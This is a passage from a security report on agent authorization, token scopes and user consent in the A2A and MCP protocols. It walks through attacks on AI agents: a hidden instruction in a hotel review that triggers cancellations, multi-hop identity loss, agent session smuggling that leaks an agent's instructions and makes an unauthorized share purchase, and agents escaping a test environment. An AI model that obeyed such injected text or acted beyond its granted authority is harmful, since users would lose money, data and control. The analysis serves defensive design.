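The study also suggests that coarse scopes lead developers to request too much. Twitter offered only three permission levels, and 75% of the sites with Twitter login requested one of the two that allowed posting. Those sites made up more than 40% of all sites that exceeded the minimum. Google offered 269 scopes, and only 3% of the sites with Google login exceeded the minimum. The number of scopes can't be the whole explanation, since Apple also offered only three and no site exceeded its minimum. Even Twitter's lowest level let a site read the user's tweets and account settings, and Dimova and colleagues argue that this gave sites little incentive to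 choose it.

These are website logins from 2021, and the published analyses of A2A include no comparable count for agents. Agent developers have at least as much reason to request more access than they need, because an agent's needs are harder to predict than a login page's.

### What A2A leaves open

Google's early A2A documentation left the process of obtaining credentials outside the protocol, and version 1.0 still sets no maximum lifetime for a token and no required level of detail for its scopes. The protocol could, for example, require agents to refuse tokens that are valid for more than an hour. According to AGNTCY, A2A also has no standard way to tie a credential to a task's identifier, so a service that receives one cannot tell which task it was meant for.

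This restraint is defensible because banks, airlines and hospitals run their own authorization servers, and one maximum lifetime would not suit all of them. If a bank offers only a broad "make payments" permission, a rule in A2A requiring a narrower one would not change what the bank offers. But the protocol's designers could have set a default lifetime for agents to use unless they had a reason not to. Without one, each developer has to choose a lifetime.

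In November 2025, Louck and colleagues compared A2A with two other protocols, CORAL and ACP, on both points. They report that CORAL's tokens expire after 24 hours by default, and that ACP recommended short-lived tokens without requiring them. On lifetime, they rate CORAL as partly protected and A2A as clearly vulnerable because A2A's tokens are "sometimes valid for hours". The contrast is odd because 24 hours is also a long time for a stolen token to work, though CORAL does have the advantage of setting a default. Their source for the lifetime of A2A tokens is their own earlier proposal, the one with the invented booking.

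They rate ACP highest on scopes because it ties a token to a particular operation, though several files in one request could still share a scope. They also credit CORAL with narrow roles, such as permission to read logs. They describe A2A's scopes as coarse, but A2A leaves scopes for the services behind the agents to define.

A2A lets an agent declare narrow permission requirements for each skill. The booking agent's card could list a "search flights" skill that needs only the "view bookings" scope and a "buy ticket" skill that needs "create bookings". Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* suggests using scopes this way to limit which skills a client can use, and advises developers to grant only the permissions a client needs.

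An A2A message has fields for its own identifier, the task, the conversation, the sender's role and the content, but AGNTCY points out that none of them names the skill the client wants to use. The booking agent has to infer the skill from the text. If the assistant writes "Lisbon to Oslo on 14 May, under €250", this could be a search or an order. Software that checks tokens before the model reads the message can't know whether to require the scope for searching or the one for buying. The easy solution is to require a token that covers every skill, but then the assistant needs permission to buy tickets just to look at fares.

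A developer can check the scope later, when the booking agent's model tries to call a specific tool. This works well if the model reaches the tool through MCP, because an MCP request names the tool. But by then the agent may have done a lot of work, and if it required a broad token to accept the request, the client has already obtained one. AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the client would name the skill and the actions it intends, but nobody has registered such an extension yet.

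### What agent frameworks permit by default

A token can also end up permitting too much because of what happens after it is issued, when one agent shares it with others. Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are software libraries that connect a model to tools and to other agents. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what such software prevents if the developer adds no safeguards. They assume that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, and consider four threats:

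- **Confused deputy:** injected text leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose.
- **Token theft:** the attacker copies a bearer token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** the attacker takes over an agent that received part of the work and holds more authority than that part needs.

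They first wrote a small "default runtime" to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes the same token to every sub-agent and tool, and lets the model decide which actions are allowed. All four attacks succeeded. This was close to inevitable, because the runtime has none of the protections that would stop them. It shows how the attacks work, but it can't show that real frameworks behave the same way, so Dantuluri and Sundi went on to examine four widely used systems:

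| System | How they examined it | Confused deputy | Token theft | Privilege escalation | Compromised sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default runtime | Ran it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
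| MCP authorization rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Vulnerable | Partly protected | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

"Vulnerable" means that the default settings do not prevent the attack. MCP does better on token theft because its rules limit each token's audience to a single server, though a thief can still use the token on that server.

The LangGraph result is the strongest of the four. Dantuluri and Sundi ran the real framework with a script in place of the model and had the script request tools outside its task, and the calls went through. This is direct evidence that nothing in that version stops such calls by default. Because no model took part, the test does not show how often an attacker could get a real one to make them.

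An inspection of the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen found no permission check. This is good evidence, but the inspection could have missed a check elsewhere in the program, and only a test would show what actually happens. The MCP result is even weaker evidence about working systems because it comes from the specification, and a real MCP server may add protections or leave out required ones.

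Reading a specification also involves judgement, as Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings show. They rate MCP's authorization rules twice against the same eight security requirements, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside other standards. The two ratings differ on three requirements: replacing keys regularly, withdrawing permission and keeping an audit record. They rate the withdrawal of permission as partly covered the first time and not covered at all the second.

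Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and they have not released their test software. They also built an authorization broker that blocks all four attacks. Their finding about the frameworks is still plausible, because none of the three claims to be an authorization system. They cite independent work on LangGraph and two other toolkits, which found that by default, none of them checks the actual values in a model's tool calls.

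None of these tests used A2A, but they matter for it because a company may well build its A2A agent with one of these frameworks, and A2A does not supply the missing checks. If the travel company's developers give their booking agent one broad token and rely on the framework to limit its use, every sub-agent may end up with the token's full authority.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The thefts from customers of Drift in August 2025 illustrate the danger of broad authority much better than the incident AGNTCY cites from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. In that incident, agents exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is weak evidence about tokens, because an agent that breaks out through a flaw isn't relying on permission that someone granted.

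Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites and connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account of the theft, in which the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took Drift customers' tokens.

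Google's first-hand report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

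One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. According to its detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), the attackers first logged in with the stolen credential on 12 August and immediately requested a list of every type of record in its Salesforce account. Over the next few days they counted its accounts, contacts and users and studied how its support team worked. On 17 August, they exported the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare later found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into those cases. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected to them.

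Neither Google nor Cloudflare lists the tokens' scopes, but the attackers' actions show that the scopes were broad. A chat agent that passes on visitors' messages may need to create a support case or look up a customer, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case at once. Cloudflare advises other companies to give each outside application only the access it needs and never to connect a vendor through an administrator's account.

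The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, but did much less damage with them. Larsen and colleagues report that the attackers used them on 9 August to read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not for other accounts at the same companies.

Shorter token lifetimes alone would probably not have prevented the theft at Cloudflare. The attackers waited more than four days between their first login and the export, so an access token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. But The Hacker News reports that they had also stolen refresh tokens, which would normally have let them obtain new access tokens. The export was also so quick that an attacker who was ready could have completed it with a five-minute token. A credential that could only create new support cases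 would not have let them export the old ones, however long it lasted.

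## How a chain of agents loses track of whose authority is being used

Drift was a single intermediary, and its customers knew they had connected it to Salesforce. A2A permits much longer chains. The user's assistant hands her trip to a booking agent, which hands the hotel reservation to a hotel agent, which may call a payment service she has never heard of. How much each service can learn about the user depends on which credential the caller presents.

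### Three ways to act for a user

When the booking agent calls the hotel agent, it can present the user's token, the travel company's credential, or a new token that names both the user and the booking agent.

| What the booking agent presents | Whom the hotel agent can identify | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user's token | The user and her assistant | The booking agent is invisible, and the hotel agent now has the token too |
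| The travel company's credential | The travel company | The user is missing, and the credential has to work for every customer |
| A new token naming both | The user and the booking agent | It takes an authorization server that both companies trust |

Replaying the user's token is easiest because the booking agent already has it. A hotel agent that checks the token's audience will refuse it. If the hotel agent skips this check, the request looks as if the user's assistant had sent it directly, and anyone who later reads the hotel's records will blame the assistant for the booking agent's mistakes. The hotel agent also gets a working token for the user's account at the travel company, which it could use to read or cancel her other bookings.

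If the booking agent uses the travel company's credential instead, it does not pass on the user's token. The booking agent can write her name in its message, but the hotel agent cannot verify it. The credential must also cover reservations for all of the travel company's customers, so if a bug makes the booking agent cancel the wrong customer's room, the hotel agent will accept the cancellation. The user can withdraw consent by revoking her assistant's token, but the travel company's credential will still work at the hotel.

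A token that names both the user and the agent acting for them keeps the most information. The booking agent exchanges the user's token at an authorization server for another one to use with the hotel agent. AGNTCY gives an illustrative sample of such a token but doesn't issue them yet. The sample names a user, Alex, as the person whose authority the agents are using. It also lists the agent now acting for Alex and, nested inside that entry, another agent in the chain. The remaining fields contain the task's identifier and permission to restart one particular service. Such tokens would reduce privacy somewhat, because they would show the hotel agent who the user is and which agents had handled the request.

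*A2A-Auth* (2026), a proposed internet standard, also favours keeping track of the user. A user has to delegate access to an agent that acts for them, and services later in the chain need the user's context to make their decisions.

Most companies seem to be far from this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent parties with their own identity. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, and the rest let agents inherit credentials made for people. These figures cover AI agents in general, not A2A in particular. A shared key is worse than the travel company's credential because it doesn't even show which of the company's agents is calling.

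Part of the reason is administrative. To let an agent call another company's agent with OAuth, somebody has to register it with that company's authorization server, exchange a secret and keep managing that secret. AGNTCY notes that each agent needs a separate registration with each partner, so a company with ten agents and twenty partners would need 200 registrations. A draft standard would let an agent use a web address as its identifier without registering first, and MCP's July 2026 rules already recommend this.

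Standards for longer chains are also immature. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0 handles one handover well but has no way to link several. They consider the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains the central gap in holding agents accountable.

### A request that reaches the user without the requester's name

The loss of identity matters most when an agent far down the chain needs the user's approval. Lotfi and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this situation, involving a user and three agents, and call it multi-hop identity loss. In the Oslo example, A is the user's assistant, B is a booking agent that an attacker controls, and C is an honest hotel agent.

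1. The user signs in to A and asks for the trip.
2. A passes the task to B and authenticates with A's own credentials. Nothing in the request proves who the user is.
3. B passes the hotel reservation to C and authenticates as B. C has no evidence that A or the user is involved.
4. C needs permission to take a deposit from the user's bank account, so it moves its task into the authorization-required state.
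5. B pauses its own task in the same way, and then A does too. The protocol has no field to record that C made the request, how many agents have passed it on, or whose trip it concerns.
6. The user receives a request that appears to come from A. She trusts A, so she approves it with her bank.
7. The bank issues a credential. A2A gives the bank no information about the chain either.
8. If the credential travels back through the agents, B handles it on the way to C. B can keep a copy and use it after C has taken the deposit.

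Lotfi and colleagues trace the problem to sections 7 and 7.6.2 of the version 1.0 specification, but two neighbouring sections also matter:

- **Section 7** keeps identity out of A2A's messages and leaves it to the connection between each pair of agents. Google's 2025 text already had this rule.
- **Section 7.6.1** requires an agent that pauses to explain what authorization it needs, unless the agents have settled this separately. The explanation doesn't have to name the agent that first asked.
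- **Section 7.6.2** lets an agent pass an authorization request to its own client by pausing its own task. This is how the chain of paused tasks forms.
- **Section 7.6.3** recommends binding a credential sent through messages to the agent that asked for it. In a long chain, nobody can reliably do this, because the protocol never identifies that agent.

The copying in step 8 is less likely under version 1.0, which keeps credentials out of messages by default. Section 7.6.3 warns that credentials sent through a chain are exposed to every agent in it. If the bank delivers the credential directly to C, B never receives it and so cannot copy it.

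But somebody has to tell the bank where to deliver it, and A knows about the request only from B. B could replace C's address with its own, or make up a request without involving C. Lotfi and colleagues don't work through this variant, but it follows from the same gap. The bank's consent screen gives some protection, since it normally names the company asking for access. A user who expects to pay a hotel might notice an unfamiliar name. She is less likely to be suspicious if B belongs to a travel company, because travel companies often take payment for hotels.

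Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A carry a signed record of who started a task and which agents have passed it on. Any agent that pauses for authorization would have to include this record. The returned credential should work at only one service, and only for an agent that holds a particular secret key, so that B's copy would be useless. They want these rules in the protocol itself because every agent in the chain has to apply them.

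As with context injection, they checked the proposal in a formal model. The attack works under the current rules and fails once they add the signed record. This result is good evidence that the current rules permit the attack, but it can't show how many real chains are exposed.

The missing record can also hide loops. If C passes part of the work back to A, each agent could be left waiting for another to obtain approval, and none would have a list showing that the chain leads back to itself. Lotfi and colleagues list this kind of deadlock as a separate finding. It can block the booking indefinitely, but it doesn't give anyone a credential.

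### The confused deputy

In the attack above, B is dishonest, but an honest agent can do just as much damage if someone tricks it into using its authority for them. This is the confused deputy threat from Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, named after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file where it would save debugging information. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, but customers did not. When a customer named the billing file as the place to save the debugging information, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

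The operating system did check permissions before it opened the file. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the check succeeded because the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file. The customer's request let the compiler write to the customer's directory, and its own job let it write to the billing file. The compiler's request to open a file did not show which of these two authorities it was using.

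The incident convinced Hardy that computers need capabilities, which combine a reference to a resource with permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer who named the billing file would also have had to give the compiler permission to write to it, which no customer had.

AI agents are much easier to confuse than the compiler. The customer could confuse the compiler only by entering a file name where it accepted one, but an agent reads web pages, emails and other agents' replies, and any of these can contain instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. For example, an agent needs permission to read a user's inbox, but anyone who can email the user can put text there.

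### Why authentication at every hop is not enough

Suppose every company in the Oslo booking authenticates its callers perfectly. The user asks for a hotel near the harbour, and the booking agent reads some reviews. One review contains a hidden instruction to cancel all of the travel company's reservations at that hotel for 14 May. The booking agent follows it and sends the cancellations to the hotel agent.

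The booking agent has correctly verified the assistant, and the hotel agent has correctly verified the travel company. The connections are encrypted, and the booking agent did send the cancellations. Every check is accurate, but none establishes where the instruction came from.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may do a particular thing for a particular person. They argue that a system should decide authorization each time an agent tries to use a tool. To do so, it needs a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where the text that prompted the action came from. In the hotel example, the second record would show that the instruction to cancel came from a guest's review, and guests have no right to cancel other people's rooms.

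Keeping the second record accurate would be difficult because a model processes the user's request and the hotel reviews together, and there is no dependable way to tell which passage caused it to act. Surapani and colleagues themselves count enforcement at the moment of action among the main unresolved problems.

Better identity information would limit the damage. If the hotel agent required a token naming the user, it could refuse to cancel anyone else's reservation. But if the hidden text asked the booking agent to cancel only the user's own room, the hotel agent would probably agree, because she is entitled to cancel it. The token shows that she gave the booking agent authority over her reservation, but not whether she wanted this cancellation.

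### The same flaw in five MCP servers

A simpler kind of confused deputy has turned up in software from several large organisations. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found the flaw in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools or data to agents through MCP. The five servers that have been fixed belong to Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

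The flaw is server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw that amit-raut reported in A2A's Python kit. Here the unchecked address comes from an agent using the MCP server, so an attacker who can influence the agent, for example through prompt injection, can choose where the server sends its requests. The server uses its own network access to reach an address the attacker chose, just as the Tymshare compiler used its own permission on a file the customer named.

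Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The software did not restrict redirects, where one web address sends the caller to another, or check the IP addresses it contacted. A public advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the IP address a domain name points to after the server has checked it. Google credited Mohiuddin with the discovery.

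JPMorgan's server offered two tools that fetched documents. One checked each address against a list of approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's security team confirmed the medium-severity problem and deployed a fix. Weaviate responded by restricting the affected settings to Google's own servers.

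Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would all make this mistake, and considers the prediction confirmed. The five cases show that the mistake is easy to make, even for organisations with large security teams, but they are weaker evidence that MCP itself is at fault. Request forgery was a common flaw in web software long before MCP, and the fixes Stanciuc describes changed individual servers, not the protocol. Five cases also can't show what proportion of MCP servers have the flaw. Mohiuddin says five more servers, all run by the US federal government, have unresolved findings. One of them handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

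Developers can test for the flaw quite easily. Mohiuddin's June draft, *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), describes a scanner that asks a server to request a harmless outside address, an address that redirects to a forbidden one, and, directly, the cloud provider's metadata address. The last is especially important because a cloud machine can often get its own access tokens there. When Mohiuddin published the draft, the scanner had worked on purpose-built test servers. The draft makes no claim about live systems.

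In the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026), Mohiuddin also proposes a broader theory that attackers can get in through one protocol and exploit the trust between protocols to reach something that only another can provide. For example, hostile text from an MCP tool might lead the booking agent to give a task over A2A to an agent with more authority. This is plausible, since many agents use both protocols and one model reads what arrives through each. But the five fixes are not evidence for the theory, because each concerns a flaw inside a single MCP server.

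### Why a summary should not come with permission to write

An agent can also pass on too much authority without being tricked. Suppose the user lets her assistant read and edit her travel documents. The assistant asks a second agent to summarise them and gives it a token with the same permissions. The summarising agent can now edit the documents. If it gives the same token to a translation agent, that agent can edit them too. This is called transitive delegation, because permission that the user gave to one agent reaches others that she never chose.

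An agent needs only read access to summarise the documents. If it can also write, text hidden in one of them could make it change a passport number or delete a visa. With read access alone, it could still produce a false summary or leak what it had read, but it couldn't alter the originals.

The risk grows with the length of the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during the job. If only the assistant can edit the documents, an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining that ability. If all three agents can edit them, the chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

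Otsuka and colleagues state the usual rule, which is that each handover must narrow the set of permitted actions and never widen it. Let P₁ be the assistant's permissions and P₂ the summarising agent's. A ban on widening means that P₂ ⊆ P₁, so the summarising agent can do nothing that the assistant can't. This alone isn't enough, because the condition also holds if the two sets are identical, as they were above. The permissions must also fit the subtask. If N is the set of actions that the subtask needs, the summarising agent should get P₂ = P₁ ∩ N, the actions that appear in both sets:

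- The assistant has P₁ = {read, edit}.
- The summary needs N = {read}.
- The summarising agent gets P₂ = {read}.

If the summarising agent also asked for permission to send email, it wouldn't get it, because the assistant doesn't have that permission. N is difficult to work out because A2A messages don't name the skill the client wants. If clients did name it, as AGNTCY proposes, the declaration would have to be limited to reducing what the client was already allowed to do, because otherwise an agent could gain a permission just by declaring it.

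Recording the chain of agents does not limit what they can do. AGNTCY's sample token lists the agents in one field and the permitted actions in another. An authorization server could add the summarising agent and the translation agent to the list and leave "edit" among the permitted actions, so all of the listed agents could still edit the documents. The list is useful for later investigations, and a service can use it to turn away an agent it doesn't trust. But under OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens, the earlier agents in the list are for information only and should not affect whether a service allows a request.

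The fix that Lotfi and colleagues propose for multi-hop identity loss has the same limitation. Their signed record would show the user who was asking, and their restrictions on the credential would control where it works and who can use it. A summarising agent that had received its token properly would meet all of these conditions and could still edit the documents if the token permitted it.

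## What a user is asked to approve, and what the approval covers

The summarising agent could edit the user's travel documents because she had once let her assistant edit them. She probably gave that permission on a screen that mentioned neither summaries nor other agents. How well an approval protects her depends on what she knew when she gave it, and on what the services that later receive it let agents do.

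### What the user needs to know

Suppose a hotel in Oslo wants a €60 deposit for her room. Before approving it, she needs to know who will take the money, how much, what for, how long the permission lasts and how to withdraw it. If an agent wants data instead of money, she needs the same details about the data. A complete request might read: "The hotel's agent will charge your account €60, once, to hold a room for 14 May. The permission ends at midnight, and you can cancel it in your banking app." An A2A message can contain this text, but A2A requires very little of it:

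| What the user needs to know | What A2A version 1.0 provides |
|---|---|
| Who will act | Nothing reliable in a chain, because a request passed up from another agent need not name that agent |
| What they will do, and with what data or money | An explanation in any wording, unless the agents have settled the details another way |
| For what purpose | No field for the purpose |
| For how long | No rule |
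| How to withdraw | Ways to refuse a request or cancel a task, but no rule on withdrawing a permission already given |

The bank's consent screen can fill some of these gaps, but only as far as the bank's scopes allow. If the narrowest scope is "make payments from your account", the user won't learn from the screen that she is paying a hotel deposit.

Cancelling the task stops an honest agent from continuing the booking, but it does not withdraw the user's consent. The token can remain valid after the task ends, and to revoke it at the bank, the user has to work out which of the permissions listed there belongs to the trip.

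Louck and colleagues count the lack of a consent mechanism among A2A's main weaknesses. They propose a consent field that states the type of data, the purpose and the recipient. The field would not state how long the permission lasts, because they handle duration separately with short-lived tokens. None of their seven proposals lets the user withdraw a permission early.

### How a paused task reaches a person

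An A2A agent can ask for permission mid-task by moving the task into the authorization-required state. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives two examples: the agent needs an access token to call another service, or a person has to approve a destructive action. The specification calls the result a "credential" in both cases, so the word can mean a token from a bank or just a record that a person agreed. An agent may also contact the person directly, and the paused task is a fallback for when it doesn't.

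For the hotel deposit, the process could go like this:

1. The hotel agent must be tracking the reservation as a task, because a simple reply has no state to change.
2. It moves the task into the authorization-required state and attaches an explanation, such as "€60 deposit needed, non-refundable after 10 May".
3. The booking agent, which gave the hotel agent this task, sees the pause. It can supply the authorization, ask someone else for it, or reply to negotiate, correct or reject the request. For example, it could ask for a room that needs no deposit.
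4. The booking agent has no authority over the user's bank account, so it pauses its own task and attaches its own explanation.
5. The assistant has the same choices as the booking agent, and asks the user.
6. The user approves the payment at her bank, which sends the credential directly to the hotel agent.
7. The hotel agent may resume work immediately, without waiting for a message from the booking agent.

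The booking agent and the assistant may not detect that work has resumed, so the specification advises them to keep a stream open, register a callback or check the task regularly. If they do none of these, the assistant could still tell the user that the booking is waiting after she has paid the deposit.

This process does not guarantee that a person makes the decision. An agent that receives the request may turn to "another human, agent, or service", or fulfil the request itself. If the assistant already holds a broad payment token, it could arrange the deposit without asking the user and still comply with the specification. AGNTCY describes the request travelling up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide, but this happens only if developers have set up each agent to pass such requests on.

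The explanation can also change as agents pass it up to the user. Each agent that pauses its task has to explain what it needs, but it doesn't have to copy the explanation it received. A language model might shorten the hotel agent's text to "The hotel needs a €60 deposit." The user would then approve the payment without knowing that she can't get it back after 10 May, although none of the agents gave her false information.

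Paused tasks have no timeout, so the user has no deadline for answering a request. Lotfi and colleagues list this as one of their eleven findings and classify it as a denial-of-service risk because a task can wait forever. It also matters for consent, because a user may approve on Friday a hotel booking that an agent requested on Monday, even though she has since booked a different hotel herself.

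### What the draft section 7.6.4 adds

The A2A project has drafted a new section of the specification, 7.6.4, about what an approval covers. Most of it assigns that question to someone else. According to the draft text that AGNTCY quotes, the protocol does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of what an agent gets back after a pause. In other words, A2A does not determine what the approval permits, what form it takes, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. The draft then sets some limits:

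- An agent must not treat the pause itself as permission to do anything.
- The agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension must define what the approval means.
- An agent must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task, unless one of those three sources provides for it.
- If an implementation requires approval for specific operations, it must define how to identify each operation and how to check the approval before carrying it out.

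This text was still a working draft in late August 2026. AGNTCY labels it a draft, and in a June 2026 copy of the version 1.0 specification, the rules on these requests end at section 7.6.3. Ghumare, who read the specification on 17 August, presents two of the draft's limits as what "the spec says". A developer who relies on Ghumare's guide could easily believe that every version 1.0 agent must follow them.

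A release might not clear this up. Agents compare only the first two parts of a version number. If the new rules arrive in a patch such as 1.0.2, agents with and without them will both report version 1.0, so a client could not tell from the version number which rules a remote agent follows.

The rule about later messages is useful, but its exception is broad. Suppose the user approves the €60 deposit, and an hour later the hotel agent tries to charge €40 for parking. Under the draft, the hotel agent can't assume that the earlier credential covers parking. But if the bank's token permits payments for thirty days, the bank, as the issuer, has arguably defined the approval broadly enough to include the parking charge.

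### Why a service cannot check a sentence

When the user starts the booking, she might tell her assistant, "Find me somewhere near the harbour, and don't book anything I can't cancel." Later she approves the deposit. If the bank offers narrow permissions, its token can limit the payment to €60 and to this hotel. The bank can enforce both limits, but it can't check whether the room is near the harbour or whether she can cancel it, because those conditions exist only in her conversation with the assistant.

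AGNTCY argues that a user needs to see both the original goal and the proposed action to judge a request. In its example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout has slowed down, and to fix the problem if that is safe. The agent passes the work to a specialist agent, which asks for permission to restart the payment service. The engineer sees both the original goal and the proposed restart. In AGNTCY's design, which nobody can fully use yet, the resulting token would permit a restart of that one service for that one task. No server could check whether the restart was safe, because the goal is written in ordinary prose.

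The person who approves a request is the only one who compares the action with its purpose, and does so only once. The token still works even if circumstances change between the approval and the restart. A token that permits fewer actions for less time can reduce the harm but can't eliminate the problem.

### How separate approvals add up

Lotfi and colleagues list "Auth Scope Amplification" as one of their eleven findings. They give it one row in a table, which places it in the interruption stage, classifies it as privilege escalation and links it to sections 7.6.1 and 7.6.2. They don't describe an attack, and it isn't one of the three findings they checked with formal models, so the evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for context injection or multi-hop identity loss.

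An agent's authority can grow as a task repeatedly pauses for the user to grant permissions. This loop between working and waiting has been described as central to how credentials accumulate in chains of agents. If the user grants the sets of permissions P₁, P₂ and P₃ at three pauses, and none has expired, the agent ends up with every permission in any of the three, P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃.

Permissions can be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose a user's bank card has expired, and she lets her booking agent change where the travel company sends her refunds. The next day the airline moves her flight, and she approves the agent's request to cancel bookings so that it can rebook her. If the agent is compromised, it can now cancel the trip and take the refund. Without access to her refund details, it could still ruin her trip, but the refund would go to her. If it could change those details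 but not cancel bookings, it would have no refund to steal until somebody else cancelled something. Each request was reasonable, but she never saw the two permissions together on one screen.

### Steps that the user never saw

A user can refuse only the requests that reach her. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack called agent session smuggling. A malicious remote agent uses an ongoing A2A conversation to send the client agent extra instructions before returning the answer the client requested.

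The researchers built a financial assistant as the client agent and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. In each of their two demonstrations, the user asked for news, and the financial assistant passed the request on:

- **Leaked information:** The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its own instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.
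- **An unauthorized purchase:** The research assistant sent instructions unrelated to the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares for the user.

The research assistant also returned the answer the user expected. The researchers could see the extra exchanges because they used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. Unit 42 notes that an ordinary chat product would probably hide these exchanges.

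The share purchase shows a limit of the authorization-required state. An agent pauses only when it recognises that it needs permission. The financial assistant already had a tool for buying shares and could use it without asking, so the protocol gave it no reason to pause. Broad permissions therefore weaken consent both by letting an agent do more and by removing occasions when it would have to ask.

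Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in A2A. The attack exploits the trust between agents that remember a conversation, and could work over any protocol that supports such conversations. The researchers had not seen it used outside their tests. Their two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against other agents. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products to detect such attacks.

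Unit 42 mainly recommends pausing before any sensitive action and asking the user to confirm it through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the app. This is sound advice, because if the model writes the confirmation request, an attacker who has manipulated the model can also influence what the user reads. Unit 42 also suggests showing users what their agent is doing as it works, and having the client compare a remote agent's instructions with the user's original request. The comparison would catch a sudden change of subject, but it might miss an instruction to buy a company's shares when the user had asked for news about that company.

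### Asking often or asking broadly

If agents have to ask before every sensitive action, users may stop reading the requests. Louck and colleagues call this consent fatigue and compare it with MFA fatigue, in which people who receive repeated login prompts eventually approve a login they did not start. The idea is plausible, but their source is an article in which Palo Alto Networks warns about the problem without measuring it, so developers cannot use it to decide how many requests a day are too many.

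That missing number matters a great deal, as some invented figures can show. Suppose an assistant carries out twenty sensitive actions during a job, and hostile text has caused one of them. The user's chance of stopping the harmful action depends on when the assistant asks:

- **Once, at the start:** The user approves a broad permission for the whole job. She never sees the harmful action, so she has no chance of stopping it.
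- **Before every action:** She gets twenty requests and is tired enough to read only half of them. Her chance is 50%.
- **Only before payments and changes that can't be undone:** She gets few requests and reads 95% of them. Her chance is 95% if the harmful action is one of these, and zero if it isn't.

Let q be the probability that a harmful action triggers a request when the system asks selectively. Asking selectively stops the action with probability 0.95q, which is better than asking every time if q is greater than 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 53%. If the user read 80% of the twenty requests instead of half, q would have to exceed 84%. The better policy therefore depends on how quickly people's attention drops, which has to be measured in tests with real users.

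When developers choose which actions need approval, they are likely to include payments and deletions but may forget actions that only disclose information. A user can't take back her passport number once another company's agent has it, so sending it should require approval too.

In this example, even a tired user is better off with twenty requests than with one broad approval. But if she stops reading altogether, the requests no longer protect her, and the travel company has twenty recorded approvals to show her when she complains.

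Two published proposals reduce how often the user is asked for approval, in very different ways. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), the draft behind the scope-aggregation approach described earlier, combines all the scopes of a workflow into one request. The user then approves kinds of action, such as "make payments", before the agent's exact actions are known.

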